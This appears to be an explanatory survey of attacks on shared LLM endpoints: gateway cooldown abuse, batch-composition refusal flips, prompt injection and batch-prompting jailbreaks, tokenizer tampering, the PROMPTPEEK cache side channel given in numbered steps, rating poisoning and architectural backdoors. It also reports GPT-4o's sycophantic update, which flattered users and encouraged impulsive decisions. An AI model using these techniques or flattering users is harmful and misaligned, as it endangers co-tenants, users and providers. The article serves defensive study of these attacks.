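# Attacks on shared LLM endpoints that harm other users without touching their prompts or responses

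## How customers share a model, and what the attacker can do

A hosted language model runs on the provider's own machines, and customers reach it over the internet. A customer sends text, called the prompt, to a network address, called an endpoint, and the model's answer comes back the same way. Most customers share the machines behind that address. In cloud computing, each customer is called a tenant, and the other customers served by the same system are its co-tenants.

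Tenants share a model because GPUs, the processors that run these models, are expensive, and a model that answers one person at a time leaves much of a GPU idle. The provider gives each tenant a separate key, quota and conversation, but all the tenants use the same copy of the model, the same arithmetic units and the same memory. A tenant with only ordinary access might therefore be able to make other tenants' answers wrong, late or less safe without reading or changing anything those tenants sent or received.

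### The path of a request

A request often passes first through a gateway, a program that checks the tenant's key and quota and forwards the request to one of several backends where a model runs. Inside a data centre, a load balancer similarly spreads requests over the available machines. Each tenant has its own quota, but the gateway may use a single record of which backends are working for all tenants, so that when one tenant's request fails on a dead backend, it can avoid sending other tenants' requests there.

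*Cooldown Landmines* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) shows how this can go wrong in LiteLLM, a gateway that the University of Minnesota, for example, uses for its teams. When a backend fails, LiteLLM takes it out of service for all tenants for a cooldown period, five seconds by default. The researchers found that a request could start a cooldown even if the gateway had rejected it because the sender's personal quota was used up. Two such requests, neither of which reached a model, pushed another tenant off both of its regular backends and onto a fallback. In another experiment, the attacker's traffic hit a real rate limit and then stopped. Three, six and nine seconds later, the model answered direct calls, but the gateway, with its cooldown set to 15 seconds, still turned the victim away. When the researchers kept separate rate-limit cooldowns for each tenant, the number of victim requests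 that went to the fallback after recovery fell from 54 in 60 to none, but there were more futile attempts while the shared quota really was used up. The researchers ran all the experiments on their own test systems. For the attack with rejected requests, they gave the attacker the backends' internal identifiers and did not measure how hard these would be to find.

At this point the model has not processed any of the victim's prompt, but another tenant may already have changed which machine will process it, or which model will, if the request falls back to a different one.

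The request then goes from the gateway to a replica, which is one running copy of the model on a single GPU or a group of GPUs working together. Each replica has its own queue. *From Tensor Buffer to Distributed Memory Hierarchy* (Li, Wang and Chen, 2026), a survey of memory management in these systems, notes that each replica normally has its own pool of working memory too. A large endpoint has many replicas, so its tenants may seldom share one. An attacker can interfere with a victim inside a replica only when requests from both are there at about the same time.

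A replica rarely works on one request alone. To produce a token, which is a word or a piece of a word, the GPU has to read the model's weights, the billions of learned numbers that make up the model, out of its memory. It can use one reading for many requests. The replica therefore computes a set of requests together in each step, and this set is the batch. The naive way to do this is to let a batch run until its longest answer is complete, while new arrivals wait. Modern servers use continuous batching: after every step the finished requests leave and waiting ones join. Kwon, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Memory Management for Large Language Model Serving with PagedAttention*, the paper that introduced the serving program vLLM, note that a newcomer then waits for a single step and not for the whole batch. (Batch prompting, where a customer puts several questions into one prompt,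 is a different thing. It mixes only that customer's own questions.)

Once a request is in the batch, the replica handles it in two phases. It first processes the prompt, all at once or in a few large pieces, and produces the first token of the answer. The delay from sending the request to receiving that token is the time to first token (TTFT). The replica then generates the rest of the answer one token per step, and each new token depends on all the tokens before it.

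To avoid recomputing that whole history at every step, the replica stores intermediate results, called keys and values, for every token at every layer of the model. The model uses them to take account of earlier tokens when it processes later ones. This store is the KV cache, and a request's own KV cache is the part of the system that is meant to be private. Kwon and colleagues put its size at 800 KB per token for a model with 13 billion parameters, or as much as 1.6 GB for a text of 2,048 tokens. Li and colleagues put it at about 40 GiB for a 70-billion-parameter model with a prompt of 128,000 tokens. Because the cache is so large, the memory it needs often limits how many requests fit into a batch.

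Bookkeeping separates one tenant's cache from another's. vLLM divides the cache memory into small blocks, shares one pool of them among all requests on the replica, and records in a table which blocks each request uses. As long as the table is correct, a request reads only its own history, but a fault in the bookkeeping can let one request continue from another's stale values.

Servers share some blocks deliberately. When two requests begin with exactly the same tokens, as when a business puts the same instructions before every question, the keys and values for those tokens are also the same, so the server can let both requests read one copy. This technique, called prefix caching, saves a good deal of computation, but the server must keep a correct count of the requests that still need a block before freeing it. Li and colleagues observe that designs that go further, keeping cached values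 in stores shared by several machines, rely on those values without specifying what isolation the designs guarantee.

At each step of generation, the model gives every possible next token a score called a logit. Under greedy decoding, which a customer usually selects by setting the "temperature" to 0, the server always takes the token with the highest logit. At higher temperatures, it draws a token at random, favoring those with higher logits, and a random seed determines the draw.

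Some providers add a safety filter before the model, after it, or both. The filter is a separate program that checks the prompt or the answer and can block it. Tenants may share the filter too. If the filter is itself a model, it has its own weights, queue and batches, and is open to the same kinds of interference as the main model.

Some endpoints also share other parts. A mixture-of-experts (MoE) model sends each token through only a few of its many sub-networks, called experts, so tokens from different tenants may compete for capacity in the same expert. A provider can also serve many customized models from one base model by giving each customer an adapter, a small set of extra weights applied to that customer's requests. LoRA is a common method for making adapters. The scheduler must track which adapters the replica has loaded.

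### Eight requests in one batch

A replica might have eight requests in its batch. One comes from a pharmacy's chatbot, where a customer is asking how far he can exceed the dose printed on a packet of painkillers. The other seven are translation, coding and other tasks, and three of them happen to come from the attacker. The experiments in Banterhearts Research Lab's *Cross-Request Safety Leakage Under Continuous Batching* (2026), a self-published report, also study one request batched with seven others. The lab calls this a conservative size and puts production batches at 32 to 256.

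In the next step the replica computes one token for each of the eight requests. All eight go through the same large multiplications, like rows of one table, and each row ought to come out as it would have done alone. Suppose that for the pharmacy's request, "I", which would open "I can't recommend that", has a logit of 21.40, and "You", which would open "You could take", has 21.37. Greedy decoding takes "I" and the customer gets a refusal. If something about the batch moves the scores by a few hundredths and puts "You" ahead, greedy decoding takes "You" instead, and because every later token builds on the earlier ones, the whole answer may comply rather than refuse. A refusal flip is a change between refusing and complying when the same prompt runs under two serving conditions. A change in the number of requests in the batch can move the scores, because the GPU may then add the same numbers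 in a different order and so round them differently.

Now two of the attacker's requests finish and no others are waiting, so the batch shrinks from eight to six. If two new requests had replaced them, the size would have stayed at eight and only the batch composition, meaning which other requests are in the batch, would have changed. The distinction matters because anyone can make batches bigger by sending more requests, whatever they contain. If composition had an effect at a fixed size, the content of the other requests would matter too, and seven attempts to extract forbidden content would affect the pharmacy's answer in a way that seven recipe requests would not.

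A tenant can also delay other tenants' requests by filling GPU memory. Kwon and colleagues found that on a 40 GB GPU, a 13-billion-parameter model's weights take roughly 65% of the memory and the KV cache close to 30%, or about 12 GB. Eight requests that all grew to 2,048 tokens would need about 13 GB of cache. The scheduler would then have to delete one request's cache or move it out of GPU memory, and that request would have to wait, whichever tenant had sent it.

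### The attacker

The attacker is an ordinary customer. In *Continuous Discovery of Vulnerabilities in LLM Serving Systems with Fuzzing*, Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) built a tool that looks for faults in serving programs by running many overlapping requests. They say such a customer controls the content of their own prompts, the parameters that the provider's interface permits, when to send each request, and whether to cancel or disconnect halfway. The attacker can also choose an adapter if the provider offers several. The attacker can repeat all of these actions, and every request is valid.

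The attacker cannot single out a victim's request, see the server's internal state, control the scheduler or choose what a spoiled answer will contain. They also cannot run code on the host or influence the model itself. Gao and colleagues assume a similar attacker, who has a normal key and sends harmless prompts, so a filter for harmful prompts would not detect the attack.

Because of these limits, the attack harms whoever happens to share the replica. The attacker sees only their own answers and how long those took, so they will often not know whether anyone else was affected. The attack seems poorly suited to harming one particular company on a large endpoint. It seems more useful against a small endpoint with few tenants, or to an attacker who wants to damage a service and does not care which of its customers suffer.

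*Architectural Backdoors for Within-Batch Data Stealing and Model Inference Manipulation* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper, considers a far stronger attacker, who can alter the model's architecture to steal the inputs and outputs of other users in the same batch and control the answers they get. No ordinary customer can do this. But the researchers also developed an analysis that traces the flow of data through a model and can prove when requests in a batch do not affect one another. They applied it to models on Hugging Face, a public repository, and found more than 200 that accidentally leak information between requests. The cause was dynamic quantization, which saves computation by rounding numbers to a coarser scale calculated from the incoming data. If the scale depends on the whole batch, one request's numbers affect how the others are rounded. Such a leak gives an ordinary customer a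 channel to other users' requests, but the channel alone does not harm them.

### Non-interference

The property at stake is known in computer security as non-interference, which Goguen and Meseguer introduced in 1982. *Noninterference, Transitivity, and Channel-Control Security Policies* (Rushby, 1992) gives a convenient test for it. The tester takes the full sequence of actions on a system, deletes every action by the party that is supposed to have no influence, and runs the rest. If the system is secure, the protected party gets exactly the same outputs as before.

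For a language model, write the victim's answer as

*y* = *f*(*x*, *w*, *r*, *s*)

where *x* is the victim's prompt and settings, *w* the weights, *r* the random seed, and *s* the state of the server while it works on the request. That state includes the other requests in the batch, the contents of the caches, the queue and the gateway's records. The provider controls *w*. Everybody who uses the endpoint has some influence on *s*. Let *s*ₐ be the state when the attacker sends a set *a* of valid requests, and *s*₀ the state with those requests deleted and all else equal. Exact non-interference then requires

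*f*(*x*, *w*, *r*, *s*ₐ) = *f*(*x*, *w*, *r*, *s*₀)

for every *x*, *r* and *a*. Zhao and colleagues state nearly the same standard in words: a request's output should depend on its own prompt and on whatever sharing the operator has explicitly configured.

Ordinary endpoints miss this standard even without an attacker. An analysis by the AI company Thinking Machines, quoted by Willison (2025), attributes most of the variation in endpoints' answers to load, which changes the batch size. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* attributes an intermittent decline in the quality of its model Claude's answers entirely to three infrastructure bugs. One of them, a routing error, affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 in the worst hour of August 31 (InfoQ, 2025).

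So the useful definition is about probabilities. The lecture notes in Purdue University's *Non-interference and Non-deducibility* define the property for deterministic programs and leave randomized ones aside as harder. For an endpoint the natural step is to compare distributions. An attack is any set *a* of valid requests for which

P(*y* | *x*, *w*, *a*) ≠ P(*y* | *x*, *w*, no *a*),

with the probabilities taken over random seeds and over the normal traffic of everyone else. For refusals, the size of the effect is the difference between the chance that the model refuses with the attacker present and the chance that it refuses without. An attacker who costs one prompt its refusal and gives another prompt a refusal it did not have has changed two answers and left the overall refusal rate where it was, so an experiment needs to count flips in each direction as well as the total.

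If *y* includes the answer's arrival time, tenants who queue for the same GPU constantly interfere with each other. Delay is therefore a matter of degree, unlike the text of an answer.

According to the Purdue University notes, no monitor can enforce non-interference by watching a program run, because the property concerns how outputs compare across different inputs and a single run has only one set of inputs. The pharmacy likewise gets only one answer, which doesn't show what the answer would have been if the prompt had been served alongside different requests. Finding out requires running the same prompt under two serving conditions and comparing the answers. Greedy decoding makes the comparison cleaner because it removes random sampling, leaving the serving conditions as the likely source of any difference.

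### What the victim loses

An attack can make the victim's answer wrong or less safe, or delay it, in the worst case indefinitely.

A lost refusal is the clearest case of a less safe answer. It harms the pharmacy's customer if he takes the extra tablets. He was not trying to trick anyone. People ask dangerous questions out of ignorance or in distress, and a refusal protects them. If the person asking does mean harm, third parties suffer. The pharmacy is also harmed, because it offered the chatbot to the public expecting the model to decline such questions, and it will have to answer for the advice. It may even have tested this exact question, but Banterhearts Research Lab points out that safety evaluations almost always run one prompt at a time, while in service the same prompt shares the GPU with dozens or hundreds of others.

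Wrong answers can be harder to notice than crashes. Zhao and colleagues tested vLLM and another serving program, SGLang, on their own machines and reported 15 potential vulnerabilities, ten of which the developers had confirmed. Some of these gave victims fluent but wrong answers while the server kept running and reported no errors. An operator who watches only for crashes and error messages will miss this, and so will a user who can't check the answer independently.

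A late answer is often just an annoyance for a person, but software usually times out and then does whatever its programmer specified. Gao and colleagues consider applications that send one question to several models and take a vote. If an attack keeps some of the models from answering in time, the one that remains can decide the result alone. A safety filter can also fail to reply in time, and whether the user then gets the unchecked answer depends on what the provider chose beforehand.

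## Differences from prompt injection, tokenizer attacks and cache side channels

Several better-known attacks on language models resemble interference through shared servers, since some also need only an ordinary account and some also leave another person with a bad answer. They differ in what the attacker must have access to, whether the attacker can choose the victim, how strong the evidence is, and what they harm. The harm can be to confidentiality (someone reads what they should not), integrity (an answer comes out wrong or unsafe) or availability (an answer comes late or never).

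| Attack | What the attacker must reach | What it harms | Can the attacker choose the victim? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interference through shared serving | The same endpoint, at about the same time | Integrity, availability | Rarely | Uneven: confirmed faults in serving programs, little sign of an effect on refusals |
| Prompt injection | Text that the victim's model will read | Integrity, often confidentiality | Often | Strong, but success rates vary enormously |
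| Batch prompting attack | A place in the same prompt as the victim's question | Integrity | Partly, by topic | Strong in simulated batches |
| Tampering with tokenizer files | The files that the provider installs | Integrity, availability | No, it hits everyone who uses that copy | Reasoning from how tokenizers work |
| Odd tokenization of one's own prompt | The attacker's own prompt | Nothing that belongs to a co-tenant | No co-tenant is a victim | Reasoning from how tokenizers work |
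| Cache side channel | A cache that still holds the victim's prompt | Confidentiality | Only with background knowledge | Strong on researchers' own servers |
| Poisoned ratings | Rating buttons, and a provider that trains on them | Integrity, for all later users | By topic, not by person | Moderate: small open models |

The formula *y* = *f*(*x*, *w*, *r*, *s*) helps distinguish these attacks. Interference through shared serving changes *s*, the state of the server. Prompt injection and batch prompting attacks change *x*, the text the victim's model processes. Poisoned ratings change *w*, the weights, and tampering with a tokenizer changes *f*. A cache side channel need not change the victim's answer.

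An attacker can interfere with other users of a shared endpoint using only valid requests and some luck with timing. Banterhearts Research Lab sees this as the attraction of its scenario, in which an attacker floods an endpoint with jailbreaks (prompts written to get past a model's refusals). However, anyone who can publish a web page can attempt a prompt injection, and an ordinary customer can use a side channel. The lab therefore overstates the difference when it argues that prompt injection requires changing the victim's prompt, a tokenizer attack requires compromising the tokenizer, and extracting a KV cache requires a side channel.

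The clearer difference is that an attacker who only disturbs a shared server neither controls what the victim's model says, as prompt injection tries to do, nor obtains the victim's text, as a cache side channel attack does. The evidence for these disturbances is also weaker in places. Developers have confirmed faults in serving programs, but the lab's flooding experiment found no significant change in overall refusal rates.

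### Prompt injection

A language model receives its input as one sequence of tokens: the developer's instructions, the user's question, and any web page, email or document that the application adds. Instructions and data look alike, so a sentence in a document can work as a command. In a prompt injection, the attacker writes such a sentence and gets it into text that the victim's model will read.

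Suppose the pharmacy's chatbot looks up product pages before it answers. A seller could write on its own page that assistants should recommend its painkiller and leave out the warnings. When a customer asks an ordinary question, the application fetches the page, and the model may follow that instruction. The seller doesn't need an account with the model provider or lucky timing, because the instruction can work for as long as the page stays up.

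The attacker can often choose the victim too, such as by emailing someone whose assistant reads their inbox. If the assistant can also send messages or open links, the attacker may inject instructions to pass on private data, which would compromise confidentiality as well as integrity.

Prompt injection leaves the injected sentence in the victim's prompt, where an investigator can find it, and rerunning the prompt will often reproduce the bad answer. After interference through a shared server, the victim's prompt contains nothing suspicious, and rerunning it on an idle machine would probably give the normal answer.

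The success rate of prompt injection depends heavily on the model, the task and the defences. It can vary widely in batch prompting, for example, where one user may be able to inject instructions into another's prompt.

### When several users share a prompt

Batch prompting saves money when many questions need the same long introduction, such as a document or a set of worked examples. The application sends the introduction once, lists the questions after it, and splits the model's reply into separate answers. One user's question can harm other users only when the application batches questions from several people, because each person then writes part of the others' prompt.

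When a replica batches requests, the model uses only earlier tokens in the same request, so it doesn't process the attacker's text while answering the pharmacy's customer. In batch prompting, it processes all the questions as one text. Batch prompting also breaks a different boundary, the one between users of the same tenant. To the provider, the whole prompt comes from a single tenant, the application, whose users can harm each other.

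Yue and Yao (2025), in *Efficient but Vulnerable*, built a benchmark called BatchSafeBench to measure the danger. They grouped 200 school mathematics problems and 200 reading-comprehension questions into 80 batches of five, then wrote 150 attack instructions with the help of GPT-4o. Fifty are instructions to add something to every answer, such as a phishing link, and suit both kinds of question. The other hundred, fifty for each kind of question, are instructions to corrupt the reasoning or the final answers. Yue and Yao paired every batch with each of the 100 instructions that suited it, adding the instruction to one randomly chosen question, which gave 8,000 batch instances.

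The attacks' average success rate was 62.8% for Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, 92.5% for GPT-4o and 93.2% for GPT-4o-mini. DeepSeek-R1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, reached 96.8% on a sample of 100 instances. Instructions that corrupted the reasoning cut GPT-4o's accuracy on the mathematics problems from 92.0% to 24.6%. No model refused an attacked batch or warned of a problem. When Yue and Yao put ten questions in a batch instead of five, the success rates fell by about four percentage points for the two smallest models and barely changed for the rest, so one malicious user could corrupt about twice as many answers with the same sentence.

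More capable models tended to be more vulnerable. Yue and Yao suspect that this is because they follow instructions more faithfully, including the attacker's. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was an exception, with an attack success rate of 69.8%, and it also gained most from a simple defence. Adding a sentence before the questions that told the model to treat each one independently cut the success rate to 0.7% for Claude and 46.2% for GPT-4o. When the attacker could add a sentence to override this defence, the rate rose to 80.9% for GPT-4o but only 1.7% for Claude. These models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the figures are a poor guide to current models, but they show that the attack's success rate can range from about 90% to almost zero depending on the model and whether this defence is used.

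Yue and Yao also examined a small Llama model and found that some attention heads, the components that relate tokens to one another, contributed strongly to the attack. These heads attended mainly to the attacker's instruction while the model was answering other users' questions. If a server computes requests separately, the heads cannot relate one user's text to another's.

The attack can also be detected because it changes the model's internal numbers. A simple classifier that used those numbers distinguished attacked batches from clean ones with 92% to 98% accuracy, depending on the model and on whether the classifier had seen the same attack instructions in training. In real traffic, where attacks are rare, most of the detector's alarms would be false. If one batch in 1,000 carried an attack and the detector wrongly flagged 7% of the clean ones, there would be about 70 false alarms for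 every real attack. But a false alarm does little harm here, since the application can answer the questions in the flagged batch one at a time.

The main weakness of the evidence is that Yue and Yao assembled the batches themselves instead of testing a live service that combines real users' questions. They also do not show how common such services are. The instructions they tested applied to every answer in the batch, but an attacker could presumably also write one that applies only to questions on one subject. An attacker who disturbs a server's arithmetic cannot choose victims this way.

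An attacker might not even need an instruction. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Safety in Batches?*, found that harmless questions can weaken a model's refusal to answer a harmful one just by being in the same prompt. They put each harmful question from two standard collections, one of 100 questions and one of 313, into a prompt with several harmless ones. When asked alone, the harmful questions got a harmful answer less than 1% of the time, on average over six models. When mixed with harmless questions, they got one 62.2% of the time in the smaller collection and 66.6% in the larger. Among recent commercial models, the rate on the smaller collection was 52% for GPT-5.3-Chat, 53% for Gemini 3 Flash and 66% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

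Long prompts alone can weaken safety training, so Kim and colleagues checked whether length explained the result. On Llama-3.1-8B, an attack that buried the harmful question in a long text used 6,654 tokens on average and succeeded 40% of the time, while batch prompting succeeded 55% of the time with 906 tokens. They also found that a model still registers a harmful question where it occurs, but that the signal fades by the end of the prompt, and fades more when there are more questions. Unrelated harmless questions weakened refusals more than related ones did, and an application with many users would naturally receive unrelated questions.

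In these experiments one person writes the whole prompt in order to get a harmful answer, which makes it a jailbreak and not an attack on somebody else. Harm to another user is an inference, though not a far-fetched one. If the pharmacy's application joined several customers' questions, the man asking about painkillers might lose his refusal because the others had asked about opening hours and sun cream. Nobody would need to intend it. An attacker who did intend it could send nothing but harmless questions, and a filter that looks for malicious instructions would have nothing to find. (This would not be a refusal flip, because the prompt itself has changed.)

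Safety filters did not make up for the weakness. Llama Guard 4, a model that checks prompts for harmful content, caught 92% of the harmful questions on their own but only 27% when each was one of nine. Training helped far more. Kim and colleagues trained two open models on 500 examples with direct preference optimization (DPO), which uses pairs of answers to teach a model to favor the better one. This cut the average success rate for Llama-3.1-8B on the smaller collection from 41.3% to 0.5%.

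An application can also avoid the problem by putting only one user's question in each prompt. It can still keep some of the saving, because prefix caching reuses the computation for the common introduction.

### Tokenizers

A tokenizer is a program that splits text into tokens, replaces each with a number from a fixed list for the model to process, and converts the model's output numbers back into text. Banterhearts Research Lab uses "token smuggling" to mean attacks that compromise the tokenizer. The phrase more often means disguising forbidden words in one's own prompt, which requires very different access.

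Someone who can change the tokenizer's files can make a working model give wrong answers. If they swap two entries in the tokenizer's vocabulary, the model may receive a different word from the one the user typed, or the user may see a different word from the one the model chose. The pharmacy's model could give the correct number of tablets, but the customer could see a different number. A cruder change could make the output unreadable or stop the server from starting.

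An ordinary customer cannot do any of this. The attacker has to publish a doctored model that the provider downloads, break into where the files are stored, or work for the provider. Security engineers call this a supply-chain attack because it reaches the victim through something the provider got from elsewhere. It harms everyone who uses the affected copy, whether or not they share a batch. A provider can detect changes made after publication by comparing the installed files with the published originals, but this doesn't help if the publisher is the attacker.

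Attacks that use odd tokenizations need no such access. The same text can often be split into tokens in more than one way. A customer can influence the split with unusual spellings or characters, or choose it directly if the interface accepts token numbers. The model may still interpret the request correctly, but its safety training probably contained few examples in that form, so it may answer a request it would normally refuse. A filter that splits the text differently from the main model may also miss a word that the main model recognizes.

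The effects of a tokenizer attack appear in the attacker's own conversation. The attacker may misuse the answer to hurt people outside the service, but the other tenants' prompts, the model weights and the server state do not change. However, strange text can break into many more tokens than normal text of the same length, which takes up more memory on the replica. The harm to other tenants then comes from the size of the request, as it would with a long prompt in plain English.

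Tokenizers also matter in attacks that try to read other users' prompts. Prompts are cached token by token, so an attacker trying to guess a cached prompt needs to know where each token ends. This is rarely secret, because providers charge by the token and some, including OpenAI, publish their tokenizers so that customers can count tokens.

### Reading a prompt through the cache

A side channel leaks information through how a system behaves, such as how long it takes, rather than through its intended output. Prefix caching creates a side channel when the server saves work on one tenant's request because another tenant's request began the same way, since the saving reveals something about what the other tenant wrote.

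Wu, Zhang and colleagues, in *I Know What You Asked*, turned this into an attack called PROMPTPEEK, which they presented at a security conference in February 2025. It recovers a prompt one token at a time:

1. The victim sends a prompt. The server answers it and keeps the KV cache for as long as there is room.
2. The attacker runs a language model on their own computer and asks it which tokens are likely to come next, given the part of the prompt already recovered.
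3. The attacker sends these guesses to the shared server as ordinary requests. A correct guess matches the victim's cached prompt for one token more than a wrong guess does.
4. The server's scheduler favors requests that match more of the cache, so the correct guess comes back earlier than it would have done otherwise. The attacker sees this from the order of the replies.
5. The attacker adds the confirmed token and starts again, until the prompt is complete or the server has deleted it from memory.

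The fourth step depends on a scheduling rule that was the default in SGLang, the serving program Wu and colleagues tested. The rule makes sense if the aim is to use the cache well.

The researchers tested the attack on a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model running on a single GPU with 80 GB of memory. Counting partial recoveries as successes, the average success rate was 99% when the attacker knew a prompt's template and wanted the details the user had filled in, 98% when the attacker knew the details and wanted the template, and 95% when the attacker knew nothing. For one set of 180 irregular, fill-in-the-blank prompts, an attacker without prior knowledge recovered 56 completely and 102 partially and failed on 22, which the researchers reported as an 87% success rate.

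Background knowledge greatly reduced the number of requests the attack needed. An attacker who had the template of a health-advice prompt needed 60 requests to learn a user's gender, age, weight and height. Without any prior knowledge, recovering a whole prompt took about 1,500 to 4,800 guesses on average, depending on the kind of prompt. Most tokens took few guesses, and rare words accounted for much of the total. In a question about the Frankish Kingdom, the token "Frank" took 4,093 guesses without background knowledge and 24 with it. The true totals are higher, since these counts leave out filler requests that the attack also needs, and the experiments that measured them had only one other user on the server.

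Cache side channels are harder to exploit on a busy server, because new requests need memory and the server deletes the victim's cache sooner. In a simulation where each user sent 40 requests every three hours, the attacker recovered nearly whole prompts with up to about 200 users, and much less beyond that. Interference inside a replica becomes easier to cause as traffic grows, because more requests share a batch.

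Wu and colleagues name three conditions for such a leak: the cache persists, customers can tell whether their requests hit it, and customers can send requests with few restrictions. On a large public endpoint, the attacker must also reach the replica that holds the victim's prompt. The researchers did not test this because they ran all their experiments locally. Some serving systems send each request to the replica with the best-matching cache, which would direct the attacker's requests to the right one. Targeting a particular person is difficult because the leaked text has no name on it, but a coworker who knows which template the target uses might manage it.

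The leak does not depend on SGLang's scheduling rule. In *The Illusion of Local Privacy*, Ibrahim, Ikram and Salama (2026) timed responses from servers with a shared prefix cache, using programs that run models on one's own hardware. Over an internet connection with an average round trip of 78.4 milliseconds, they could separate cached from uncached prefixes perfectly for all four models tested. In a simulation, the two stayed distinguishable when network delays varied with a standard deviation of up to 100 milliseconds, so ordinary network noise cannot be relied on to hide the signal. In July 2026 the researchers counted 32,723 publicly reachable servers running Ollama, a popular program of this kind, though the count does not show how many serve several people or share a cache between them.

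They also found a more direct failure in llama.cpp, another such program. A client with a valid login could restore a conversation that the server had saved for a different tenant, and did so in all 200 trials. This is a missing permission check rather than a side channel, since the attacker doesn't have to guess anything. The fix is to check who owns a conversation before restoring it.

The natural fix for prefix caching is to give each user a separate cache. vLLM finds reusable blocks by a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the tokens so far. If the hash also included the user's identity, an attacker's guess could match only the attacker's own earlier prompts. Two customers with the same introduction would each need their own copy, but the longest introductions tend to be a company's own instructions, which it would still reuse across its requests.

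If the provider separates caches by API key, all the customers of the pharmacy's chatbot still share a cache, because the pharmacy has one key. They also share a template, and the attack took the least effort when the attacker knew the template. To protect them from each other, the pharmacy would have to tell the server which customer each request comes from.

Wu and colleagues also suggest that a scheduler could ignore small differences in how much of the cache a request matches, so that an attacker would have to guess several tokens at once. Providers could also hide cache activity from customers or watch for large numbers of near-identical requests. The researchers reported the problem to SGLang's developers, OpenAI, Anthropic and ByteDance. By publication, ByteDance had acknowledged it and SGLang's developers were discussing changes. None of the tests used a commercial endpoint, so they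 don't show which providers let customers share a cache.

PROMPTPEEK extracts information about the victim's requests without changing the answers, though they may arrive a little later. In terms of non-interference, the roles are reversed, because deleting the victim's requests would change what the attacker sees. Giving each user a separate cache stops the leak but does not address shared arithmetic, and a server with perfectly consistent arithmetic can still leak what is in its cache.

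### Ratings that train the next model

Many chat services ask users to rate answers with a thumbs up or down, and some providers use the ratings in later training. Someone who gives misleading ratings can then affect people who never use the service at the same time as the attacker. These attacks are a borderline case. They need only ordinary access and valid actions, and they don't read or change anyone else's prompt or response in transit. But they work by changing the weights, which the earlier definition of an attack holds fixed. Including them requires comparing *f*(*x*, *w*ₐ, *r*, *s*) with *f*(*x*, *w*₀, *r*, *s*), where *w*ₐ are the weights after training on the attacker's ratings and *w*₀ are the weights without them.

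*LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) describes a way for users to teach a model false statements through ratings, even though they cannot write the answers they rate. The attacker asks the model to choose at random between a true statement and a false one, and gives a thumbs up whenever it picks the false one. In the training data, this looks like a user who liked an answer. Both smaller models and GPT-5 produced the false statement often enough for the method to work.

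The experiment used simulated ratings, not a live service. Zephyr-7B, an open model with seven billion parameters, was trained on 2,000 rated answers, 10% from the attacker and the rest from a public collection of preferences. The attacker's false statements described an animal that does not exist. When a multiple-choice question later offered the invented description and a denial, the model chose the invention 51% of the time, up from 5% before training. That rose to 65% when the attacker had also included the target question in the rated prompts. Scores on a short test of general knowledge hardly changed.

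Honest ratings did little to weaken the attack. In a test with false financial news, with 100 poisoned examples among 10,000 honest ones, the model still chose the false headline 73% of the time, compared with 34% without poisoning. Hillel and colleagues conclude that the number of poisoned ratings matters more than their share. If that holds for large services, millions of honest users would protect a model less than one might expect.

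The results are much weaker when the model has to write its own answer. With up to 5,000 examples, as many as 40% of them poisoned, the model reverted to its earlier answers about both the imaginary animal and the news. The invention appeared only when the attacker supplied 5,000 of 10,000 examples, and then in 16% of answers. A single user of a real service is unlikely to supply half of its ratings. The effect was stronger for insecure programming, where 60% of the model's programs left out a security check after just 200 poisoned examples. The researchers think it is easier to make a model favor something it already does sometimes than to teach it something new. Models also sometimes comply with borderline requests already, so refusals might be similarly easy to shift, but none of the tests covered them.

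The training method matters too. The main experiments used a method that learns from individual thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings. With DPO, which learns from pairs of answers, the effect was 11% in multiple choice and 5% in free text. This is far below 51% or 65%, though Hillel and colleagues call it comparable. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) reports a similar gap with a stronger attacker, who supplies the training examples instead of only rating answers. After DPO training with 10% of the pairs poisoned, two models preferred the attacker's answer on nearly all of the poisoned pairs. On new prompts, however, one model wrote what the attacker wanted only 30% of the time, and the other only 7%.

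Something similar happened by accident in late April 2025, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that made it flatter users, endorse their doubts, feed their anger and encourage impulsive decisions. OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed this to too much focus on short-term feedback. Its fuller account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains that the update had added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as a new reward in training. Together with other changes, this weakened the main reward, which had been keeping flattery in check. People tend to rate agreement highly, so ratings from many users with no malicious intent helped make the model worse for everybody.

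The episode shows that ratings can affect the weights of a major service and that the usual checks can miss the result. It does not show that one person could cause such a change, and OpenAI attributes it to several changes in combination. Automated tests and a trial with a small number of users looked good. Some expert testers felt that something was slightly off, but OpenAI released the update anyway and began to withdraw it within days. Anyone could notice the change of tone in almost any conversation. A false claim about one drug or company would be harder to notice because it would appear only when somebody asked about it, and a test of general ability would probably miss it.

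## How the number of requests in a batch can change an answer

The size of a batch can change a request's logits because it affects the order in which the GPU adds numbers. The GPU rounds after each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a different sum.

### Rounding and the order of addition

Computers store most of a model's numbers in floating-point form, as a limited number of digits plus an exponent that gives the scale. Suppose a computer keeps three digits and has to add 1230, 4 and 4. If it adds from left to right, it gets 1234, which it rounds to 1230, and the same happens when it adds the second 4. If it adds the two fours first, it gets 8, then 1238, which it rounds to 1240. Floating-point addition is therefore not associative, meaning that (*a* + *b*) + *c* can differ from *a* + (*b* + *c*).

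Real hardware keeps more digits but has the same problem. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025), the source of the remark about load that Willison quoted, gives an extreme case. Adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ leaves 0, while subtracting 10²⁰ from itself and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. The lab also took eight numbers that should sum to exactly zero, added them in 10,000 random orders, and got 102 different totals, all tiny.

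A language model does a vast number of such sums. Each number a layer outputs is typically the sum of thousands of products, and any rounding difference carries into the next layer.

### Why the batch affects the order

A kernel is a program that carries out one operation on a GPU, such as a matrix multiplication, using many processor cores at once. An H100, a common data-centre GPU, has more than a hundred cores. A large batch has enough separate sums for each core to compute whole ones. With a small batch, many cores would be idle, so a fast kernel splits each sum into pieces, gives them to different cores and then adds the subtotals. In the three-digit example, one core adding from left to right gets 1230. If one core has the 1230 and another adds the two fours, the subtotals are 1230 and 8, and their total rounds to 1240.

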